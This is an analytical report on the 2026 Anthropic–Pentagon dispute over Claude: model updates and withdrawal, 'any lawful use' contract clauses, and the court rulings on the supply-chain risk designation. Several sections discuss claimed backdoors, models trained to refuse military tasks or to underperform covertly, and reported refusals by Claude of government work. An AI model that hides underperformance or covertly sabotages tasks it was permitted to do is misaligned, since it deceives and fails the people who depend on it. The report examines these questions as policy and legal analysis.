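The two sides could have used these scores to check compliance without giving Anthropic a view of military operations. For example, an auditor with a security clearance could have reviewed the high-scoring prompts and reported only whether anyone had broken the policy. But a filter that checks one prompt at a time may miss surveillance that staff carry out through thousands of harmless-looking requests.

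### Updates and withdrawal

Anthropic cannot remotely alter a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, although suppliers of online software can often change a product overnight. A deployed model does not change or degrade by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before the department approves it. Lin explains that the testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not perform or supervise the evaluation. Anthropic could offer a stricter model, but the Pentagon could keep the old one, though it would then miss any improvements in the new version. Updates are also a poor response to a breach on a classified network, because Anthropic would probably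 not know about it.

Withdrawing service has similar limits. A supplier can immediately cut off a customer's access to its own commercial platform, but Anthropic cannot shut down a copy of Claude already running on a classified system. It could stop supplying new models and technical help, or end its agreement with an integrator such as Palantir. The software would keep working, and the integrator would face conflicting demands from its supplier and its largest customers.

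Events in early 2026 showed how hard it can be for a government to remove a model it no longer wants. According to reports cited by Abiri, Claude went on processing targets in the war with Iran after Trump had told agencies to stop using it, because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that his company was still using it. Trump had allowed six months for the change, so the continued use did not defy his order, but it suggests that if a supplier had the technical means to withdraw its model from a system suddenly, doing so would be very disruptive.

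### The backdoor claim and the fear of a later version

In his March memorandum, Michael assumed that Anthropic kept control of Claude after deployment. He wrote that the company could disable its technology or change the model's behaviour during an operation if it felt the Pentagon had crossed its "redlines". The department, he argued, would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Lin found nothing in the government's records to explain how the company could do any of this.

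By the time Lin ruled in August, the government had backed away from the claim about access. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It also offered no evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a deployed model, and Lin treated this as a concession that the company had no such ability. The Pentagon had audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government did not claim the audit had found anything suspicious.

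Lin inferred the concession about access from the government's failure to contest the point, so it is weaker than an outright admission. But the government possessed the systems and had a strong reason to contradict Anthropic if it could. Anthropic's brief makes a narrower claim than some summaries of the case suggest, because it describes the company's lack of access in classified environments "under existing arrangements". Anthropic might have access to a future service that it hosted itself.

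The government then made a different argument, that Anthropic could secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a later model before handing it over. The company would not need a backdoor. A model trained to refuse certain military tasks, or to do them badly, would behave that way on the classified network without further action from Anthropic.

Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of tasks it plans to use it for and decides when to install it. She added that many other technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their products. The government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a change, though her ruling did not require proof that they would catch everything. The tests are probably much better at catching open refusals of common tasks than slightly worse advice in rare circumstances, because testers may never recreate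 those circumstances. That makes the Pentagon's fear more plausible for hidden underperformance than for open refusal, but the government identified no sign that Anthropic had planned either.

The government's argument also undercuts its demand that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. If a supplier can secretly train its views into a model regardless of what it has signed, the Pentagon would have had the same reason to worry even if Anthropic had accepted its terms. Lin read the government's filing as conceding that Anthropic would have faced the measures even if it had accepted on 27 February. The D.C. Circuit gave Hegseth more latitude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job.

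### How supplier policies can narrow a commander's options

Wei and Shu approach these limits from the commander's side. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's ability to keep control of six parts of a decision that uses AI:

- which outputs may inform which actions;
- how the system divides tasks among models, backups and human reviewers;
- which version of a model it uses and when that changes;
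- what the system refuses to do or refers to someone senior;
- the logs and other records needed for a review;
- final approval before anyone acts on a recommendation.

They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough. If the model declines to analyse some possible plans, an officer who must approve every strike still makes the final decision, but chooses from a shorter list and may not know what is missing.

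Wei and Shu describe several ways a supplier could have this effect without formal authority over the military. Its restrictions may be in the contract or in the model's behaviour, and an update may change what the model will process. The possibility of withdrawal gives the supplier bargaining power. If the military depends on the supplier's documentation, it may be unable to work out why the model suppressed or altered an answer. Staff may also get so used to what the model will and won't do that the supplier's policies shape their idea of what is normal. All of this can happen even if the supplier has no bad intentions.

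The paper dates from March 2026, before Lin's final ruling. It fits a commercially hosted service better than Claude on a classified network, where the Pentagon controls both the installed version and the prompts, although Anthropic knows much more about how it trained the model. Wei and Shu's concerns about contractual restrictions and growing dependence still apply. They plausibly suggest that staff gradually adopt a supplier's outlook, but they offer no evidence that this has happened.

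Wei and Shu's solution is a state-owned layer of software between the AI models and the people who act on the results. The models would supply analysis in a common format. The state's software would choose a model for each task, apply the military's own rules and keep full records. An authorised person would have to approve any action with serious consequences. Wei and Shu also propose that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. They have not tested the design experimentally, and they base it on a proprietary framework whose internal methods they do not disclose.

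A system like this could help when a model refuses a task by sending the task to another model, but it would not remove a limit in a contract. If the Pentagon had agreed not to use Claude for mass surveillance, it would still break that agreement by using Claude for that purpose through its own software.

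## Contracts that allow all lawful uses

A limit in a contract still applies whatever software a military puts around the model, so the Pentagon set out to remove such limits from its contracts. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum required an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused the provision. OpenAI, Google and xAI have each accepted some version of it, though only fragments of their agreements are public.

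### What the clause changes

Under an ordinary usage policy, the supplier lists the uses it forbids, and a customer needs its permission for any of them, even those the law allows. An all-lawful-uses clause removes the list and permits any legal use. An officer with a new use in mind asks a government lawyer whether it is legal and doesn't need to consult the supplier. The supplier can object only by arguing that the use is illegal, usually after the government's lawyers have decided that it is legal.

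The clause permits only legal uses, so it matters when a supplier might want to refuse one of them. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, Anthropic wanted bans that applied whether or not the government considered a use legal, while OpenAI's contract would permit surveillance or weapons uses that fit existing law and Pentagon policy.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports the Pentagon's argument that defence software must be available for all lawful purposes without further constraints. One practical argument for this is that the department wants to switch between several companies' models. If each company had its own list of forbidden uses, staff would have to remember which rules applied to which model.

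However, the clause is a recent addition. In the newsletter article *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's original contract did not include it and that such explicit wording is unusual in defence contracts. The second claim is plausible because the makers of most military equipment never try to restrict lawful uses, so the Pentagon has no reason to ask them to promise not to.

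A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses may still keep some control through other contract terms. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a company's rights depend on how the government buys the product, the type of contract and what the two sides negotiate. A contract could allow all lawful uses but also let the supplier run filters that block some of them. If those terms conflicted, which one applied would depend on the rest of the contract.

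### What "lawful" leaves open

Executive branch lawyers first decide whether a use is lawful, and often nobody reviews their decision. A court can rule only if someone with a right to sue brings a case, and people under secret surveillance rarely know they are being watched. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, recalls Justice Department memos from the early 2000s that defended dragnet surveillance and torture as legal. Officials treated the memos as law for years before the department revoked them. During that time, a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have had little contractual basis for refusing to help.

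Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also points out that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a foreign intelligence statute. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the statute had never authorised this, but for most of the programme's life the people running it could treat it as lawful.

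The law may also change during a contract. A clause that simply refers to the law would normally change with it, so the government could do less if Congress restricted purchases of personal data and more if Congress relaxed the rules on wiretaps. But many limits on the military are in executive orders and Pentagon directives, which the executive can rewrite without Congress. It is unclear whether a use that breaks only a Pentagon directive counts as unlawful.

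Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because the government keeps most of the terms secret. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a critic of the deals, complained to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details of its agreements with eight companies. She requested the full text and asked whether all eight had the same terms and whether any had got narrower language than the Pentagon offered Anthropic. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

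### The terms OpenAI accepted

More is public about OpenAI's deal than about the others, mainly because the company published extracts. It reached the agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI posted the next day, lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems. The contract language below that list is weaker. It begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols.

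The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the published sentence does not stop the model from directing it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every strike.

OpenAI relies more on where the model runs. The deal covers only cloud deployment, and the company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on an "edge device", such as a computer inside a drone. This is a good argument about drones that must keep flying after an enemy jams their radio link, but a weaker one about weapons that stay connected, or about software in a data centre that sends them target coordinates.

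In the February text's surveillance terms, the Pentagon promised to follow the Fourth Amendment and several other authorities when handling "private information", and not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of such information about US persons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that this wording would not have covered location, browsing and financial data that the government buys from brokers. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael to rework the contract. Altman told staff that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

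On 2 March, OpenAI published two new sentences, which Axios reported the parties had not yet formally signed. One provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody shall intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. In the other, the department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement. Laperruque calls this exclusion meaningful but asks how it would apply in joint task forces, and whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the department run a task for it.

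OpenAI says that later changes in the law will not loosen its limits, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The extracts only partly support this. They give the date of Directive 3000.09, January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but they give no date for the "Department policy" in the sentence on human control or for the "applicable DoD directives" on surveillance. An unpublished clause may fix the date for all of these rules. The question became practical in June 2026, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09.

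OpenAI says it can check compliance itself. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the model's training and the filters around it) and runs that stack in the cloud, where it can update the filters. If this works as the company describes, OpenAI has far more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude on classified networks. OpenAI also promises to keep security-cleared staff "in the loop". According to The Intercept, the 27 February contract says OpenAI engineers will help government staff use the system, including at combatant commands. The government blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight", so the public cannot tell whether those engineers are allowed to stop anything. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Ending it would be a drastic response to a single disputed use, and the company might hesitate if it wasn't sure of winning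 in court.

The Pentagon also wanted a model that would do what staff asked, since a legal right to use a model for a task is of little help if the model refuses. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a contract document that describes "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. Neither side has released the final text. The document is decent evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed.

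This makes it hard to explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's red lines after rejecting Anthropic's. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes one explanation from Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official. He wrote that the OpenAI and xAI contracts refer to existing legal authorities and include some agreed safety mechanisms, and that Anthropic had turned down the same compromise. His account fits the February text, in which nearly every limit is tied to existing law. It fits the March sentence on purchased data less well. If that sentence forbids something the law allows, the Pentagon gave OpenAI the kind of limit it says no supplier may have.

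### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

On 8 July OpenAI published a broader set of principles for national security work. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the post announcing them, confirms that they cover its existing work for the Pentagon. In its summary of the principles, OpenAI rules out support for three uses:

- mass domestic surveillance;
- high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, without appropriate human judgment and accountability;
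- uses that evade legal obligations, oversight or accountability.

A more detailed list treats the use of force as a separate, fourth item. Some of these exclusions go beyond existing law, but others add little to it.

On surveillance, OpenAI rejects "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" within a country. This covers analysis of data the government already holds and protects everyone in the country, including foreigners. But it does not exclude a programme that officials have authorised and given some rules. The bulk collection of phone records, for example, had court orders and rules on who could search the database. OpenAI also rules out inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using them to disadvantage those people, which the law does not always forbid.

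The limit on high-stakes decisions probably adds the most to existing law. OpenAI will not support a system that automatically determines whether someone meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention, and no general US statute requires human judgment in every such decision. The ban on evading legal obligations mostly covers conduct that is already illegal, so its main effect is to give OpenAI its own reason to withdraw.

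The passage on force is close to the Pentagon's directive. A human does not have to approve every action, as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", although OpenAI promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate large parts of it. This already matters because, according to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that staff using Maven had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and preferred them to Anthropic's models.

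In the announcement, OpenAI repeats that its contract allows "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" and calls this consistent with its principles. But a weapon that chooses its own targets within an area set by a commander is autonomous under the directive, and the principles do not rule it out. The contract sentence OpenAI published is no stricter than the principles, so the company could not cite it to argue that its contract is stricter.

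Enforcement depends mostly on OpenAI and what it can learn about a deployment. The company plans to review proposed uses through a set process that builds up precedents, which it compares to case law. It plans to share these precedents with its staff where secrecy permits. It may narrow, suspend or end a partnership over "sustained or systemic misalignment". But the Pentagon is bound only by what it signed, and OpenAI has not shown that the July wording is in any contract.

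OpenAI doesn't want to supervise the government either. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) describes that oversight as the job of elected officials and public institutions, and offers oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits. OpenAI also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, but Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed which uses it means as an open question in late November.

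### Google, xAI and the cloud companies

Musk's xAI accepted the clause before OpenAI did. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that the company had agreed to "all lawful use", when Claude was still the only model on the military's most sensitive systems. Little is public about xAI's limits beyond Lewin's mention of agreed safety mechanisms.

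Google followed with a classified deal in late April. Most of what is known about its terms comes from one report by The Information, which other outlets repeated. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agreed that the department should not use them for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the deal, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, gives Google no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it kept control of its own.

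Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected publicly, writing that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (quoted in Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The reported wording supports him, because "should not" is weaker than "shall not" and a supplier with no veto can do little about a use that the government considers lawful.

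By then Google had dropped the pledge against weapons work it made after the Project Maven protests. Fortune (2026) reported that when employees objected again in 2026, the company told them in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms, and that refusing might bring serious legal and business risks. Anthropic's experience made the second argument stronger. It also means that a company's signature is poor evidence that it thought the clause was a good idea.

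Google still turns down some military work. Tom's Hardware reports that the company withdrew in February from a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. A company that has accepted a clause allowing all lawful uses can still refuse to build a new weapon for the Pentagon, but it has largely given up its say over how the Pentagon uses the general-purpose model it has already supplied.

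On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Reflection, a start-up. It added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department's statement, quoted by DW, describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) explains that Amazon and Microsoft provide the computing infrastructure for other companies' models. Their consent still matters because a cloud company could otherwise use its own terms of service to impose limits that the model's developer had given up.

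Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has made its contract public, and the terms may differ. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one contractor, which it does not name, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI documents it received, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may contain one.

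### One request under three sets of terms

Suppose an Army command that guards part of the US border has bought six months of location records from a data broker. The records cover two million phones in the United States, each identified by a code instead of a name. An analyst asks a model to work out where each phone is at night, match the addresses to a marketing database and return the likely owners' names. Laperruque cites a real military purchase of this kind of data, in which US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users.

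The request may well be legal. Samir Jain, who also works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune (2026) that US law currently allows the government to buy such data in bulk and have AI analyse it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's reading of *Carpenter* supports this view. But the executive branch has never published its full legal reasoning, and according to Laperruque no independent court has ruled on the practice.

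Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans applies even if the request is legal. Naming the owners of two million phones looks like a clear breach, because the analyst has no particular suspect and most of the owners are probably American. Smaller requests are harder to judge, because it is unclear from the public wording whether 500 phones near a base would count as "mass". It is also unclear whether the ban protects a foreign student living in Texas. Anthropic would also be unlikely to find out about the request.

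The February version of OpenAI's published terms might have allowed the request, since data on open sale is arguably not "private information". On an ordinary reading, the March version forbids it, because the analyst is deliberately using commercially acquired data to identify Americans and find out where they sleep. OpenAI's terms set no minimum number of people, so in this respect they are stricter than Anthropic's.

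A government lawyer could still argue for the request in several ways:

- The government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting information, so searching data it already has might not count. The words "or use" point the other way, but the published terms do not define "tracking" or "monitoring", and matching names to phones once might be neither.
- The ban begins "consistent with applicable laws". If that phrase limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, a lawful request is allowed.
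- The ban covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. This would help more if the command had bought the data to study foreigners and picked up Americans incidentally, which is the case that worries Laperruque. It helps little when the analyst asks about US residents in particular.
- "US persons" in the foreign intelligence statute means mainly citizens and permanent residents, so the foreign student may again have no protection.

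OpenAI's filters might block the request regardless of the lawyers' view, and the published extracts do not make clear whether the Pentagon could then insist on its right to all lawful uses. The July principles cover analysis but do not clearly resolve the matter either, because a commander who approved the project and set rules for handling the names could say that it was authorised and constrained. The answer would be simpler if the analyst worked for the NSA, which OpenAI says may not use its services under this contract.

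If the contract has an all-lawful-uses clause and no other limits on use, the only question is whether the request is legal. The command's lawyers would probably approve the request, reasoning that the government may analyse any data it may buy. The supplier could object that the Fourth Amendment forbids the search, but no court has decided whether it does, and the supplier would have to argue this without seeing the data. It is unclear whether the clause would exclude a request that broke only an internal Pentagon rule on handling Americans' data.

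The reported wording of Google's contract might not change the result. Even if "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies to surveillance as well as to weapons, the Pentagon could argue that there was appropriate oversight because an analyst wrote the request and would check the names.

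## Excluding a supplier as a security risk

When Anthropic refused the all-lawful-uses clause, the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. Section 4713 gave it a stronger option by letting an agency keep a supplier's products out of the work that other companies do for the agency. Hegseth designated Anthropic under Section 4713 in March 2026, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September (192 F.4th 537). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The judges disagreed mainly about the meaning of "manipulate" in the statute, which affects how many other suppliers the government could exclude.

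### The steps in Section 4713

The law covers nearly all information technology, including cloud services, and it expires at the end of 2033. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, an agency normally has to take four steps to exclude a supplier:

1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action, after reviewing any available risk assessment and finding a "significant supply chain risk".
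2. The agency notifies the supplier and, as far as national security allows, explains the basis for the recommendation. The supplier has 30 days to respond. The notice stays confidential until the agency decides.
3. The agency head considers the response and consults the chief information security officer. The agency head must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and must specify which purchases the decision covers.
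4. The agency notifies Congress, listing the less intrusive measures it considered and explaining why they were not reasonably available.

A supply chain risk exists if "any person" could sabotage a product, or could "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" its design, operation or maintenance, among other things, "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information on it. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone has already done this.

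After making the findings, the agency can reject the supplier when it awards contracts. It can also bar its contractors from using the supplier as a subcontractor, which is serious for Anthropic because much of its defence work came through companies such as Palantir.

The exclusion applies to contractors through a standard clause in their contracts. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the clause forbids them to provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". A contractor cannot use Claude to write software for the Pentagon under such a contract. It is less clear whether its accounts department can use Claude, or whether its engineers can use another company's product that includes Claude. Defence contractors have been asked to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products, and some may drop Claude completely because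 they can't tell which uses are forbidden. Anthropic could therefore lose business that the statute does not let the Pentagon forbid.

### Acting before giving notice

An agency head who finds that an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action can exclude a supplier before hearing from it. They can delay the notices to the supplier and to Congress, and have 60 days after the written determination to carry out the exclusion. The agency must tell Congress within seven days of excluding the supplier. As soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency, it must notify the supplier, promptly consider the response and make any appropriate changes.

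The agency head can use these shortcuts only "to the extent necessary" to deal with the emergency. None of them expressly allows skipping the joint recommendation, and the agency head must still make the written findings.

Hegseth made the urgency finding on 3 March, and the designation took effect before Anthropic could respond. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) describes the company's second petition, which challenged the June decision in case the first petition did not cover it.

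Katsas writes in the D.C. Circuit's opinion that a supplier has 60 days after notification to petition that court, and that no other court can review the exclusion. The agency must also review its exclusions every year.

### The refusal to suspend the designation

On 11 March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation until it decided the case. Courts deciding such requests usually consider how likely the applicant is to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, and how a suspension would affect others and the public. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that Anthropic gave evidence that contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars could be cancelled. The company also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it.

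On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to stay the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the order came from Henderson, Katsas and Rao, the same judges who decided the case in September. They weighed Anthropic's financial losses against court interference in the military's supply of AI during a war, and concluded that the "equitable balance here cuts in favor of the government", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

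How apt this comparison is depends on what a suspension would have done. It need not have forced any commander to use Claude, because the Pentagon could still have ended its own agreement and bought other models. It would mainly have let contractors use Claude in their Pentagon work again. But some of those contractors supply software that commanders rely on, and three judges could not easily have worked out which systems mattered to the war with Iran.

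The judges agreed to hear the case quickly, but the designation had been in force for more than six months by the time they ruled. Henderson took part in the April order and sided with Anthropic in September. This is consistent, because the April order dealt with temporary harm and the September ruling with whether the designation was legal.

### What counts as manipulation

Anthropic argued that Section 4713 requires a bad motive because the definition refers to sabotage and malicious acts. The majority, Katsas and Rao, disagreed. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, citing the company's rehearing petition, that they read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Training a model to refuse certain tasks arranges its design in a way that affects what it does, so they held that Anthropic's training was manipulation,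 even though the company was open about it.

Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but thought the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority could rule for the Pentagon and still have "no quarrel" with Judge Lin, who had held the Section 3252 designation unlawful in August, because Section 3252 suggests hostility much more strongly than the provision the majority was applying. It refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it.

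The wording of Section 4713 partly supports the majority's reading. "Maliciously" applies only to introducing an unwanted function, and "extract data" has no motive attached. If Congress had wanted to require malice for everything on the list, it could have put the word at the start of the list. The definition also covers "any person", not just an adversary.

On the other hand, such a broad meaning of "manipulate" makes the more specific words almost redundant, because anyone who sabotages a product or maliciously adds a function has also arranged or controlled some part of it. The second half of the definition does not narrow its scope much either, since designing a product always involves deciding how it will function.

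In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, arguing that Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind. The statute's text is less conclusive. Congress was evidently thinking about foreign companies when it barred agencies from excluding an otherwise qualified supplier "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership", but nothing in the text limits the statute to such companies.

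### The evidence the majority called ample

Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. In his summary he relied on three facts:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks.
- These restrictions had prevented Claude more than once from doing what government users asked.
- A dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

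The majority concluded from these facts that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might therefore "fail to engage".

To support the first point, Katsas describes how Anthropic trains Claude on its published constitution and trains it not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. This shows that the company knows how to build its values into a model, but it is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, because Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models.

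The best-documented refusal, at the CDC, involved the commercial version of Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the majority relied on such incidents even though Anthropic had later resolved them. The incidents show that training can interfere with government work, but not that Anthropic would use training to win a contract dispute.

The dispute over the operation is the hardest to assess. If Anthropic believed that its terms forbade the operation, the Pentagon had good reason to worry about how the company would interpret them next time. But Michael wrote in March that the terms clearly allowed it, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection. The disagreement that Katsas describes may have been little more than one executive's comment to a contractor.

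By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. According to the Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note, the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory update it. Anthropic said in a filing, quoted in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, that the government's switch to fears about future models confirmed that this was "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification".

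The statute deals with risk, so the Pentagon did not have to prove that Anthropic had ever interfered with a mission. But the evidence that interference was possible is stronger than the evidence that it was likely. The majority's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how far judges defer to a defence secretary's predictions about what a supplier will do.

### Less intrusive measures and the missed steps

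The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and switched suppliers instead of issuing a designation, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. The company argued that the designation "branded" it as a threat to national security. According to the National Law Review article, the majority were sceptical, noting that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. They added that cancelling the contract for the same stated security reasons would have damaged the company's reputation just as much.

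Neither point fully answers Anthropic's argument. A rising valuation shows that investors remained confident, but the company may still have lost business. And the Pentagon can usually cancel a contract for convenience without accusing the supplier of anything.

The majority had a better argument about contractors. Cancelling Anthropic's own agreement would not have removed Claude from Palantir's software, for instance. The Pentagon could have reviewed its systems one by one and excluded Claude only where a refusal would be dangerous, but the judges accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty of that review.

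Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's rules on notice and response. According to the rehearing petition, the majority treated these failings as harmless because hearing from the company beforehand "would not have affected" his decision. Courts often let a decision stand if an agency's mistake did not change the result.

Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic had spent months explaining its position to the Pentagon, and the department reached the same decision in June after receiving the company's response. However, Hegseth had already announced on 27 February that his decision was final. If an official's firm public commitment helps to show that a hearing would have been pointless, officials who have made such commitments can most easily justify skipping the hearing, even though they most need to listen to the supplier. The 30-day period is useful to suppliers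 largely because it lets them respond before the agency has committed itself.

The due process claim raised a similar problem under the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give people a fair chance to object before it takes away something the law protects. When the government needs to act quickly, it can offer that chance afterwards. The majority held that a later chance to object was enough for Anthropic, because the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then let it respond.

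There is reason to doubt that the situation was urgent. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close". But the Pentagon could have had good reason to immediately stop contractors from adding Claude to new systems, even if it needed months to replace the model in existing ones.

### The speech claim

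To win its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that the Pentagon excluded it because of protected speech. The majority found that Hegseth excluded the company because it would not accept a contract term the department considered essential, not because of protected speech.

They pointed out that the Pentagon had not retaliated during years of public advocacy by Anthropic, and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's views alone did not provoke the designation, but officials may still have lost patience when the company made its case publicly during the negotiations. Lin had found unlawful retaliation in the California case, so the two courts reached different conclusions about officials' motives in the same dispute.

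The majority's distinction also leaves a supplier with little protection if it explains its refusal in public. The explanation is protected speech, but the refusal to sign is a commercial decision that the government can respond to. When a supplier does both, a court has to work out which one the government was reacting to.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson concluded that Anthropic's conduct did not fall within Section 4713. (The Clearinghouse's summary mistakenly reports that she thought it did.) She relied on the principle that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to the specific items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious interference, so in her view it covers only manipulation that is intentionally subversive or deceptive. She argued that the majority's broader reading effectively removed the references to hostile and deceptive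 conduct from the statute.

She had taken much the same view at oral argument in May, when she called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department". She asked Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, whether she had missed some evidence that the company was a "bad actor". Dunbar replied that all the evidence suggested the opposite. He accepted that the statute could be read broadly or narrowly, but argued that even if it covered reckless behaviour that created a risk of sabotage, Hegseth had not accused Anthropic of that.

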